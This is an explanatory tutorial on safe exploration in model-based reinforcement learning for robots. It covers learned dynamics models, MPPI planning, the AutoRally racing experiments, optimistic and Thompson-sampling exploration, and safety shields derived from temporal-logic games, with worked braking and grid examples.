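# Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning with shields and planning

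## Why can a robot's exploration be unsafe, and what do models and shields do about it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and recording the results. In robotics, the program controls a physical machine. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, a list of numbers such as its position and speed, and it takes an *action*, such as applying a motor torque or a braking force. After each action the program receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the goal is to learn one that collects as much reward as possible over time. (Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) At the start the program has no record of which actions lead to high reward, so the robot has to do some *exploration*, which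 means trying actions whose results nobody can yet predict.

Unlike a program learning a board game, a robot can break things when it explores. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) gives two examples. A mobile robot that crosses rough ground at speed may flip over or break an actuator, and a factory arm that inserts pegs into a board may damage its gripper or drop pegs where only a person can fetch them. An engineer can recognise these failures after they happen, but would struggle to specify beforehand which states and actions lead to them. The risk is high early in training because a policy typically starts from random parameters, so its first actions are unpredictable and often unsafe (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

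A robot can make its mistakes in a physics simulator before the finished policy is moved to the hardware. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, but adds that a simulator that is both fast and accurate takes a great deal of work to build, and may be impossible to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact. If the simulator is poor, the robot has to do at least some of its learning on the real hardware.

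### Learning a model and planning with it

Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the number of real trials a robot needs. The program learns a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action, and uses the predictions in place of some real trials. As the robot acts, the program records each state, action and next state. It then refits the model to all the recorded data and makes a new plan for the robot to follow, and the cycle repeats. To plan, the program simulates candidate action sequences in the model and chooses one that scores well. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), for instance, simulates many randomly perturbed sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better.

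Learning a model can greatly reduce the real experience a robot needs. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a training loop for the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot that needs fast control. The robot sends its data to a laptop, where software retrains the model, uses it as a simulator to train a policy, and sends the policy back to the robot for another round. After 11 minutes of real driving, which is very little experience for a machine of this kind, the policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that planned with a nonlinear model. The result covers only one robot and one baseline.

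A learned model also introduces a hazard. The planner looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates. This is called *model exploitation*, and it can cause a collision when the robot is near an obstacle. Frauenknecht and colleagues express it as a bound, η ≥ η̂ − C, where η̂ is the return (the summed reward) that the model predicts for a policy, η is the return the robot actually gets, and C is the most by which the model can overestimate the return. C grows with the worst mismatch between model and reality in the region where the program uses the model, and with how far ahead the model predicts.

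### The car and the wall

A car driving straight toward a wall is a simple example of what a safety check has to do. The car's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². Braking constantly at this maximum rate, it stops after v²/(2a) metres, so from 10 m/s it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m.

The car is now 6 m from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s. Even if the driver brakes as hard as the car allows, it will hit the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 6) ≈ 6.3 m/s. The crash is already unavoidable, but a check that detects only collisions would find no problem, because the car has not hit anything yet.

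The *safe set* contains the states in which no safety constraint is violated at that moment. If a car that stops exactly at the wall counts as safe, these are the states with d ≥ 0. A *recoverable state* is one from which some available controller can still avoid every future violation, which for the car means d ≥ v²/10. At 6 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car is in the safe set but is not recoverable, because it needs 10 m to stop. At 7 m/s it would need only 4.9 m, so its state would also be recoverable.

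A robot's distance from obstacles therefore does little by itself to determine whether it is safe. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot with clear space around it may still be bound to collide because of its speed, its orientation or an obstacle moving toward it. Whether it can continue safely also depends on the limits of its motors and the range of its sensors. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), begins its discussion of safety with the same observation.

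Planning does not automatically prevent this. Yang and colleagues ran an emergency-braking task with a controller that planned five steps ahead and did not constrain the plan's final state. Near the end of the run, the vehicle violated the constraint despite braking as hard as it could. The controller had made its mistake several steps earlier, when every constraint was still satisfied and the coming violation was beyond the end of its plan. A long enough horizon fixed the problem, but each extra step requires more computation and, with a learned model, gives prediction errors more time to build up.

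### What a claim of safety can mean

Researchers use the word "safe" for claims of different strengths. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety, and it helps to know which level a method aims for before comparing its results with those of other methods.

The weakest aim is to have few violations on average. The designer gives each violation a cost and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget, or adds a penalty to the objective. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the requirement. Most work on constrained reinforcement learning takes this form, which Frauenknecht and colleagues consider insufficient in many situations. That seems right when the violation is a collision with a person, but a budget may be exactly what an engineer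 wants for minor wear on a gripper.

A stronger aim is to bound the probability of a violation by requiring the constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − α. The strength of this guarantee depends on the period that the probability covers. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, states the requirement for a single time step. If α were 0.01 and the steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would finish without a violation only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real steps are not independent, so the true figure may well be higher, but a small α per step does not by itself make the whole run safe.

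The strictest aim is no violations at all, under stated assumptions. Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. For the car, the proof that it won't crash if it starts braking at 10 m or earlier assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop, so if it starts braking at 10 m, it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption doesn't hold on that road. A probability bound that engineers have checked against many real stops may therefore be more trustworthy in practice than a hard guarantee that assumes a braking rate nobody has measured.

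Safety claims also differ in when they hold. *Training-time safety* means avoiding failures while the robot is still learning, but many methods are claimed only to make the finished policy safe. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, a policy after 50 training steps drove into states from which a later violation was inevitable. After 10,000 steps the problem had essentially gone. A test of the finished policy would have shown none of the early failures, which would have damaged a real car. Pflueger and Everett similarly criticise methods that train a neural network to recognise unsafe actions, because they remain prone to violations while the network is still learning. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety both during learning and in the final policy, partly to avoid costly hardware failures.

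### Noise and lack of data

The example so far has assumed that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². A learning robot has to find this value out, and its predictions can then be wrong for two unrelated reasons.

One source of uncertainty is random noise. Grit on the road and tyre temperature make apparently identical stops differ by a few centimetres, however many stops the car has made. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little data and shrinks as the robot collects more. If the car has only ever braked from below 5 m/s, its model's prediction for 10 m/s is an extrapolation and may be badly off, but a handful of stops from 10 m/s would remove most of that uncertainty. The car can therefore reduce its safety margin for missing data as it gains experience, but it always needs a margin for noise.

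There are two common ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions which, after fitting to the recorded transitions, gives both a mean and a variance for the prediction at any new state and action. The variance is usually small near the recorded data and grows with distance from them. A *model ensemble* is a group of neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the same data. The networks' predictions roughly agree where the data determine the answer and differ more elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as the uncertainty estimate.

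Both of these only estimate the model's actual error. The variance of a Gaussian process depends on prior assumptions about the noise and how smooth the dynamics are, and Frauenknecht and colleagues treat ensemble disagreement as a proxy that works if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. Gaussian processes also become slow on large datasets, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a popular fast approximation usually underestimates the variance. An underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because it may let the car hit the wall, while an overestimate only makes the car brake earlier than it had to.

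Planners and safety checks use the estimate of epistemic uncertainty in opposite ways. A planner favors exploring where uncertainty is high, because a new measurement there would improve the model most. A safety check should be more cautious in those same places, because a prediction of "no collision" is least reliable there.

### The shield, and where it sits in the loop

A *shield* is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a safety rule. Control engineers usually call much the same thing a "safety filter". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets two requirements for a shield. *Correctness* means that no sequence of actions that passes the shield can break the safety specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. *Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action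 only if that action could endanger safety. Both are needed, because a shield could meet the first alone by keeping the car parked, or the second alone by allowing every action. A shield that meets both would let the planner drive the car freely as long as the car could still stop after the next action, and would brake otherwise.

A correct shield has to act early because some states that are still safe are no longer recoverable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down well before anything abnormal happens. In another of their examples, a hot-water tank must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and the valve has to keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and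 the tank could reach its limit before the valve was allowed to close.

In this example, the learner has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield needs only bounds on the inflow and outflow. A shield can therefore work with much less than a full dynamics model, provided that its bounds cover everything that can really happen. Looser bounds make it intervene more. If an engineer can guarantee only that a car's brakes deliver between 3 and 5 m/s², a correct shield has to start braking from 10 m/s when the car is 16.7 m from where it must stop, even though 10 m might be enough. The intervention still counts as minimal given what is known about the brakes.

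Put together, the parts run in this order:

planner → shield → robot → dataset → refitted model → planner

Zhou and colleagues' system, which they tested on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, follows this order closely. Before each episode, the program draws one dynamics model from its current probability distribution over models (Thompson sampling), and MPPI plans as if that model were true. A safety constraint that allows for model error then corrects the action if necessary. The robot executes the resulting action, the program adds the new transition to the dataset, and a regression updates the model for the next episode.

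Because the shield is the last step before the motors, its guarantee need not depend on how good the planner is or how boldly it explores. This is fully true only if the shield has its own source of knowledge about the robot. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the planner and the safety constraint both use the same learned dynamics, so an optimistic error could make both wrong at once. Safety then depends heavily on the allowance for model error, which they compute from the model's past errors.

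Alshiekh and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a conservative model before learning begins. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, but that in practice they seldom are. The natural remedy is to learn the dynamics, but the shield needs a good model, and learning a good model requires data from places that the shield cannot yet certify as safe. This difficulty drives most of the research on the subject. A car that has never braked from above 5 m/s can learn how its brakes behave at 10 m/s only by braking from that speed, without knowing beforehand whether it will stop in time. A strictly correct shield with no information beyond the car's own data might hold the car below 5 m/s indefinitely.

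*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that works from a learned model and reaches a perfect safety record in every test environment once the Gaussian processes are properly calibrated. This is a strong result, but the condition matters because the robot has the least information before calibration.

Most methods start with cautious limits and relax them over time. Suppose an engineer vouches that the car can decelerate at 3 m/s² or more. At 10 m/s, the shield must then brake when 16.7 m remain. If repeated stops support a bound of 4.5 m/s², it can wait until 11.1 m remain. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe learned safety filters that loosen in this way as the model's well-known region grows. But the initial bound of 3 m/s² came from the engineer rather than the car's own data. Alshiekh and colleagues note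 that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with external knowledge. Every method needs such knowledge in some form, whether a bound on the model error, a controller that engineers already trust, or a first batch of safely collected data.

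## How does MPPI plan with a learned model and seek useful data?

MPPI is a form of model predictive control. It uses the dynamics model to plan a short way ahead, executes only the first action, measures the robot's new state, and plans again. Many model predictive controllers need a smooth cost and approximate the dynamics with simple functions. MPPI instead simulates many action sequences and combines them, so its dynamics model can be a neural network and its cost can jump abruptly, for instance at the edge of a track.

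### One planning cycle

The planner starts each cycle with a nominal action sequence u₀, u₁, …, u_{T−1}, which is usually what remains of the previous plan. *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Wagener and colleagues, 2017) gives the steps:

1. Make K copies of the nominal sequence and add random noise to every action. Copy k contains the actions u_t + ε_t^k, where each perturbation ε_t^k comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
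2. Simulate each copy in the dynamics model, starting from the robot's current state.
3. Sum the costs along each simulated run, including a terminal cost for the last state. The total for copy k is S_k.
4. Compute exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ) for each copy, where S_min is the lowest total and λ is a setting called the *temperature*. Divide by the sum over all copies, so that the resulting weights w_k add up to 1.
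5. Change each nominal action by the weighted average of its perturbations: u_t ← u_t + Σ_k w_k ε_t^k.
6. Execute u₀, shift the remaining actions forward by one place, fill the empty last place with a default action, and repeat from the newly measured state.

Subtracting S_min keeps the computer from rounding every exponential to zero when all the totals are in the thousands. It does not change the weights, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

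Suppose a car is approaching a bend and its nominal first action is to accelerate at 1 m/s². The planner tries three perturbed copies of the plan with λ = 2. The first changes the acceleration by +0.5 and has a total cost of 10, the second changes it by −0.5 and has a cost of 12, and the third changes it by +2, runs wide in the simulation and has a cost of 20. The exponentials are 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007, which give weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The action changes by 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 2 ≈ +0.24, so the car accelerates at 1.24 m/s². The copy that ran wide has almost no influence on the result, even though its perturbation was the largest. The same three weights apply to every later action in the plan, because each weight belongs to a whole copy.

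The *cross-entropy method* is closely related to MPPI, but it averages a fixed share of the best copies equally and discards the rest. In the example, keeping the best two would average +0.5 and −0.5 and leave the action unchanged, even though one of them scored better. The usual version also refits the spread of the noise to the copies it kept and then samples again. If those copies are close together, the spread can shrink until all the new candidates are nearly identical. To prevent this, the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describe setting a minimum spread.

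### Where the weights come from

The exponential weights are the solution to an optimisation problem. Let P be a reference distribution over action sequences, normally zero-mean Gaussian noise, and let S(V) be the cost of the states that a sequence V leads to. Instead of searching for a single best sequence, we look for the distribution Q that minimises

E_Q[S(V)] + λ · KL(Q ‖ P).

The first term is the average cost of sequences drawn from Q. The second is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. The best Q has a density proportional to p(V) · exp(−S(V)/λ), where p is the density of P. If two sequences are equally likely under P and their costs differ by ΔS, the one with the lower cost is exp(ΔS/λ) times as likely under Q. In the example, ΔS = 2 and λ = 2, so the ratio is e ≈ 2.7, which is the ratio of 0.73 to 0.27.

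There is generally no direct way to draw samples from this ideal distribution, so MPPI approximates it with the closest Gaussian that has covariance Σ. The mean of that Gaussian equals the mean of the ideal distribution, and the planner estimates it from copies scattered around the nominal plan. Because the copies are centred on the plan rather than on zero, their totals need a correction, λ Σ_t u_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ ε_t^k, which makes a copy more expensive if it pushes further in the direction the plan already takes. (The costs of 10, 12 and 20 above already include it.)

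Older path-integral methods required the action to enter the dynamics linearly. Williams and colleagues removed that requirement with this derivation, which made it possible to use a neural network as the model.

If half of the good copies pass a tree on the left and half on the right, their average may drive straight into it. Lee therefore advises simulating the averaged plan before executing it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the problem in theory but did not find it harmful in their tests, even in a field of obstacles. Frequent replanning probably helps, since the copies on one side score better as soon as the robot drifts that way. Still, the robot usually executes a plan that the planner has not simulated or scored, so good scores for the copies don't guarantee that this plan is safe.

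### Horizon, samples, noise and temperature

The *horizon* is how far ahead the planner simulates. If it is too short, the planner detects a coming violation too late to avoid it, as happened in the braking task of Yang and colleagues. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) notes that short horizons do the most harm when rewards are rare, and describes using an estimate of all cost beyond the horizon as the terminal cost to remedy this. With a longer horizon, the learned model's predictions can become less accurate. In a simulated quadrotor task, Williams and colleagues found that the model's predicted position was off by about 1.5 m after 2.5 seconds.

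The *sample count* K is the number of alternatives the planner compares. More copies usually cover the possibilities better and make the average less erratic, but each cycle requires K model evaluations for every step in the horizon. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel. As Lee points out, more copies do not correct a wrong model, since they all share its error.

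The *noise covariance* Σ sets how far the copies stray from the nominal plan. With too little noise, the planner considers only slight variations on that plan, and with too much, most copies are useless. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, add that useful sequences are hard to sample for a highly unstable machine. Independent noise at every step makes the controls jittery, so they smooth the updated sequence with a filter. They also centre just under 1% of the copies on zero instead of the nominal plan, so that the planner can start afresh if a hard bump has made the old plan worthless.

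The temperature λ determines how strongly the planner favors low-cost copies. With λ = 0.5, the best of the three copies in the worked example would get 98% of the weight and the acceleration would change by +0.48. With λ = 20, the weights would be 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 and the change would be +0.50. The changes are similar because the planner nearly adopts the best copy at the low temperature, while the large perturbation of the worst copy pulls the average up at the high temperature. The temperature has the same units as the cost, so doubling all the costs has the same effect on the weights as halving λ, and a value that works for one task may not work for another.

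Lee suggests monitoring the effective sample size, 1/Σ_k w_k², which would be 3 if the three copies had equal weights. It is about 1.7 in the original example and 1.04 with λ = 0.5. A value near 1 means one lucky sample determines the plan, but even a high value does not show that the plan is safe or the model is accurate.

### The AutoRally experiments

Much of the early hardware evidence for MPPI with a learned model comes from AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale, 22 kg electric off-road car that Georgia Tech researchers raced around a dirt oval about 30 m across.

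Williams, Wagener and colleagues first recorded about 30 minutes of human driving. The driver zig-zagged, slid, accelerated hard in a straight line, and drove both slowly and as fast as possible, spending three minutes on each manoeuvre in each direction. They used these data to train a small neural network, with 1,412 parameters, to predict the car's accelerations. Forty times a second, the planner simulated 1,200 possible trajectories, each 2.5 seconds long. This required 4.8 million network evaluations per second, which ran on the car's own graphics card.

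The car got around the track at a target speed of 9 m/s with a model trained only on the human's driving. It then drove 45 laps in five rounds, and the researchers retrained the network on the new data after each round. The average lap took 10.98 seconds in the first round and 11.11 in the last, so retraining brought no noticeable improvement. The researchers suggest that the initial data already covered the car's behaviour well, because the driver had collected them for that purpose. They then permitted more sliding and raised the target speed in steps to 13 m/s, which the car never reached. The average lap fell to 9.74 seconds, but the car finished only two of its three runs at this setting.

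The initial data mattered even more in their simulated quadrotor task, where the aircraft had to cross a field of obstacles. Without initial data, it failed repeatedly. The aircraft succeeded after the network had trained on 30 minutes of flight by a planner that used the true dynamics, and its final performance was within 10% of that planner's. On a real quadrotor, the early failures could have been crashes. In both tasks, the initial data came from a source that could already control the machine, which is one form of the outside knowledge that safe exploration needs.

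Williams, Drews and colleagues then ran a much larger test of over 1,700 laps, or more than 100 km. They compared MPPI with a version of the cross-entropy method. They tested both methods with the neural network and with a simpler physics-based model, at three target speeds and in both directions.

With the neural network, MPPI completed every lap in five of its six settings. In the sixth, driving clockwise at a target of 11 m/s, it completed 76% of laps. It completed every counterclockwise lap at the same target speed. In the clockwise runs, the network predicted that the car would turn more sharply than its steering angle implied, but the car turned less and ran wide. The researchers attribute this error to the training data, because the human driver had reacted slightly differently when going clockwise. This is a good reason to collect varied data, since an error that was harmless at low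 speed caused nearly a quarter of the laps to fail at high speed.

The cross-entropy planner completed only 66% of its counterclockwise laps at 11 m/s. It had to use the best 20% of its copies even when some of them left the track, whereas MPPI could give those copies almost no weight. However, the cross-entropy planner's successful laps were faster, averaging 8.42 seconds against 9.27 for MPPI. Both planners used the same cost function, so a heavier penalty near the track edge might have closed some of the gap in reliability but made the laps slower.

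In these experiments, the planner heavily penalized leaving the track, which is a simple way to build in safety. A person could also stop the car by remote control, but no shield checked the car's actions.

*AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) reports that MPPI had driven the car several hundred kilometres. *Vision-Based High Speed Driving with a Deep Dynamic Observer* (2018) used a neural network to estimate the car's position on the track, so that it could also drive without a surveyed map. *MPPI-Generic* (2024) is a software library for running MPPI on graphics processors. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024) compares fixed car models with models that adapt during the drive, using MPPI as the controller for both.

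Lee also describes a four-legged Unitree Go1 controlled by MPPI running on an ordinary multicore processor. MPPI perturbs a handful of joint targets and interpolates between them, rather than perturbing every action. Learned neural models have also worked on other legged robots. Nagabandi and Kahn (2017), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*, report that a six-legged robot learned to run from 17 minutes of real experience.

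### Why the planner's noise is not exploration

At every step, MPPI uses its current model to simulate 1,200 random variations of its plan. These simulations help it find a better plan under that model, but they don't explore the real system, so they can't show whether the model is right. If a car has only ever braked from below 5 m/s, its planner can simulate a thousand stops from 10 m/s, but all of them will rely on the same extrapolation from slower stops.

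The robot executes only the weighted average of the copies, which removes most of the noise. If all 1,200 copies had equal weights, the random part of the executed action would be about 35 times smaller than the perturbation of a single copy (√1,200 ≈ 35). The random part is larger when a few copies have most of the weight, but it still does not steer the robot toward anything it needs to measure.

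Nine AutoRally laps per round at the same target speed gave the network thousands of new measurements, but these came from the kind of driving already in its first dataset and did not improve its performance. A robot that always executes the plan with the lowest predicted cost may never visit the places where its model is worst. If the model wrongly predicts a high cost for a manoeuvre, the robot avoids it and never collects the measurements that would correct the error.

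An engineer can make the robot explore by adding random noise to the actions it actually executes, and sometimes this is enough. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, note that simple random search suffices to learn efficiently when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. They consider it unlikely to work for more complex nonlinear systems, where they expect the robot to need a deliberate strategy. For example, random jitter in a car's throttle would take a very long time to produce one clean stop from high speed.

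### Planning with an optimistic or randomly drawn model

Kakade and colleagues propose such a strategy, the *Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control* algorithm, or LC³. It assumes that the next state is W φ(x, u) plus Gaussian noise, where φ is a known list of functions of the state x and action u, and W is an unknown matrix that the program must learn. A regression on all the data so far gives a best estimate of W and a region of plausible values around it. The region is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in directions that they barely cover.

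Before each episode, LC³ searches the policies and the plausible models together and selects the pair with the lowest predicted cost. Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the robot does as well as the model predicted, it has sacrificed no performance by using that policy. If it does worse, the new data help rule out the overly favourable model. Either way, the robot mostly tries behaviour that might turn out to be best, rather than behaviour that looks poor under every plausible model.

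The main result of Kakade and colleagues is a bound on the *regret* of LC³, which is the extra cost that the robot accumulates because it does not know the dynamics from the start. They prove that the expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes only about doubles the total regret, so the average regret per episode halves. The bound depends only on how much there is to learn from the data, and not explicitly on how many functions φ contains.

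The proof assumes that φ is known and that the program can solve the optimistic planning problem exactly, although that problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. As a practical substitute, the paper suggests Thompson sampling combined with a planner such as MPPI. Instead of searching for the most favourable plausible model, the program draws one at random from a normal distribution around the best estimate and plans with that. The drawn models differ more where the data leave more doubt, so the robot tries something different in each episode there and behaves nearly the same way where little doubt remains.

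Kakade and colleagues only conjecture a similar bound for this version. *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) proves the square-root rate for the narrower case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Robots use a nonlinear model with MPPI as an approximate planner, so their setup has less theory behind it than readers might expect from the name LC³.

Low regret also does not rule out crashes. Suppose a car's true braking rate is 4 m/s², and the data so far give a normal distribution for this rate with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. The task rewards braking as late as possible from 10 m/s in front of a wall, so in each episode the planner draws a rate from the distribution and starts to brake at exactly the distance that rate requires. If it draws 3.5 m/s², the car brakes 14.3 m from the wall and stops with 1.8 m to spare. If it draws 4.4, the car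 brakes at 11.4 m, but it needs 12.5 m, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. Half of all draws are above 4, so half of these episodes would end in a collision, even though the distribution is centred on the true rate. An optimistic planner that treated everything from 3 to 5 m/s² as plausible would use 5, brake at 10 m and hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

A collision only adds to the total cost used to calculate regret, so the car's average regret can still approach zero if it stops colliding after the first few episodes. Zhou and colleagues, who use LC³ as a baseline for their shielded system, ran it without a safety constraint 100 times on a simulated cart-pole and 100 times on a simulated quadrotor. It left the safe set in every run. These results show that efficient learning does not guarantee safety, but they do not show how often unshielded exploration fails in general, because the tasks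 were designed to make the constraint matter.

### Rewarding uncertainty or penalising it

A planner can also look for informative data more directly by including the model's uncertainty in the cost of each copy. Let σ_k be the total epistemic uncertainty along copy k, measured for instance by ensemble disagreement. An *exploration bonus* subtracts βσ_k from the cost, giving S_k − βσ_k, where β sets the weight given to new information. An *uncertainty penalty* adds the same term, giving S_k + βσ_k.

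Suppose two copies have costs of 10 and 12, and the networks' predictions are close together for the first (σ = 0.5) and further apart for the second (σ = 2). With λ = 2 and no uncertainty term, the second copy gets 27% of the weight. A bonus with β = 2 changes the scores to 9 and 8 and raises the second copy's share to 62%, which steers the planner toward unfamiliar situations. A penalty of the same size changes the scores to 11 and 16 and lowers that share to about 8%, which steers the planner away from them.

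The bonus should count only epistemic uncertainty, so that it fades as the robot collects data. If the bonus also rewarded random noise, such as the variation in how a car slides on loose dirt, the car could keep returning to the dirt without learning anything more. A small bonus weight β hardly changes the plan, while a large one can make the robot neglect its task.

A penalty on uncertainty keeps the robot where the model is accurate, which is sensible when the robot has an immediate job to do. Lee cites work by Arruda and colleagues in which a real robot pushes objects with MPPI and accounts for uncertainty in its contact model. Lee also cautions that such a penalty is only a preference in planning, not a calibrated probability of success. An uncertain plan can still be favored if its predicted cost is low enough. A robot that avoids unfamiliar states also gathers little data about them,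 so they remain unfamiliar and the penalty continues to keep it away. For example, a car with a strong penalty might never drive faster than in its first dataset.

### How planning turns model errors into danger

A penalty on uncertainty also helps counter model exploitation, which can occur even when the planner has no flaw. If 1,200 copies all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest predicted cost will be about 6.7. That prediction is low only because it is the minimum of 1,200 noisy numbers, and a planner that picked that copy would still incur a cost of 10.

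The averaging in MPPI reduces the effect. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and there are many copies, the weights shift the average error by s²/λ toward lower cost. In this example, the weighted average of the predicted costs would be about 9.5 with λ = 2 and about 8 with λ = 0.5, so a low temperature makes exploitation worse. Real errors are more harmful than this calculation suggests, because similar action sequences have similar errors and each cycle starts from the previous plan, so many small shifts toward the same error can add up.

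Errors also grow along the horizon. The model usually learns to predict one step ahead, and each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Williams and colleagues note that in the worst case the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their view, MPPI limits the damage because its horizon is short and it replans constantly from the measured state. Their quadrotor performed within 10% of the ideal despite prediction errors of more than a metre, which supports this view. But replanning helps only if the robot can still recover when it detects the error. For example, a car that has started to brake too late may detect the error within a fortieth of a second and still be unable to stop in time.

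In a simulator, model exploitation partly corrects itself. The robot goes where the model is too favourable, the result is worse than predicted, and the next regression removes the error. Deliberate optimism works in much the same way. On real hardware, the robot may have to collide with something before the model is corrected.

An exploration bonus adds to this risk because data tend to be scarce in dangerous states. A human driver collecting the first dataset avoids hitting barriers and rolling the car, so the data contain few examples of the moments before a crash or rollover. The model's uncertainty, and therefore the bonus, will often be high in those states. A large collision penalty steers the planner away only if the model predicts the collision, and its predictions are least reliable where data are scarce.

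The useful measurement need not be dangerous. The car can measure its braking rate with a full stop from 10 m/s, whether it starts braking 12 m from a wall or in an empty car park. A bonus based only on the car's speed and braking force would be the same in both places, so the planner would have no reason to choose the car park unless its predicted costs favoured it. The cautious shield from the previous section would make the car brake when 16.7 m remain, so the car could make the same measurement and still stop in time.

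## How does a shield judge a single action?

To judge an action, a shield has to predict the next state and check whether it is recoverable. This is easiest when an engineer supplies the model before the robot starts acting. If the robot has a limited number of states, software can work out the allowed actions for each one in advance and store them in a table. If the states are continuous, as distances and speeds are, the shield usually evaluates a formula instead.

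### A safety rule as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". For their water tank, G(level < 100) requires that the tank never overflow. The rule G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. Software translates the rule into a *safety automaton*, which tracks the part of the past that the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve closed. The engineer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse finite-state model that includes everything the real environment might do.

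The abstraction and the rule together define a game. The robot picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits, and the robot loses if it breaks the rule. The *winning region* contains the states from which the robot can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. These are the recoverable states according to the abstraction.

Suppose a robot moves on a three-by-three grid surrounded by walls. At each step it can stay still or try to move one cell up, down, left or right. The bottom-right cell is a stairwell, which the robot must never enter. The cell above it is oily, and a robot there may slide into the stairwell no matter which action it takes. The top-right cell is a steep ramp that always carries the robot down onto the oily cell.

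The algorithm starts with every cell except the stairwell. It then repeatedly deletes any cell where every available action could take the robot out of the remaining set. The first pass deletes the oily cell, because the robot may slide into the stairwell from there. The second pass deletes the ramp, which leads only to the oily cell. The third pass deletes nothing, so the winning region is the six cells in the left and middle columns. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the robot in those six cells. The only action it blocks is "right" from the middle column. A robot in the top-middle cell therefore cannot step onto the ramp, even though it would not reach the stairwell until two steps later.

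The shield blocks that step even if the robot would slide on the oil only once in a thousand visits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a less restrictive shield would not be correct. For every action their shield blocks, some environment that fits the abstraction would give the robot a non-zero chance of breaking the rule, no matter what it did afterwards.

A rule that depends on the past requires more game states. In one simulated grid world, the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the game needs separate states for a robot that has just arrived on a bomb and one that has already waited there. The game for the water tank, which has a three-second rule for its valve, has 602 states.

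The software computed the shields for the 9 × 9 and 15 × 9 grid worlds in two seconds or less. Another experiment simulated a car that had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. A neural network chose the car's heading from its position and direction, but the shield needed only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

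These were small simulations, and the grid-world shields used exact models of their environments. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the robot, and from then on the shield allows every action. An engineer would probably want a more cautious response. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues also consider the method practical only for small discrete state spaces, because of the computation needed to build the shield beforehand (*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

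### Blocking only the riskier actions

If people or other vehicles move unpredictably around a robot, every action may leave some chance of a collision, however small. The winning region is then empty, and no correct shield exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes how likely a violation is.

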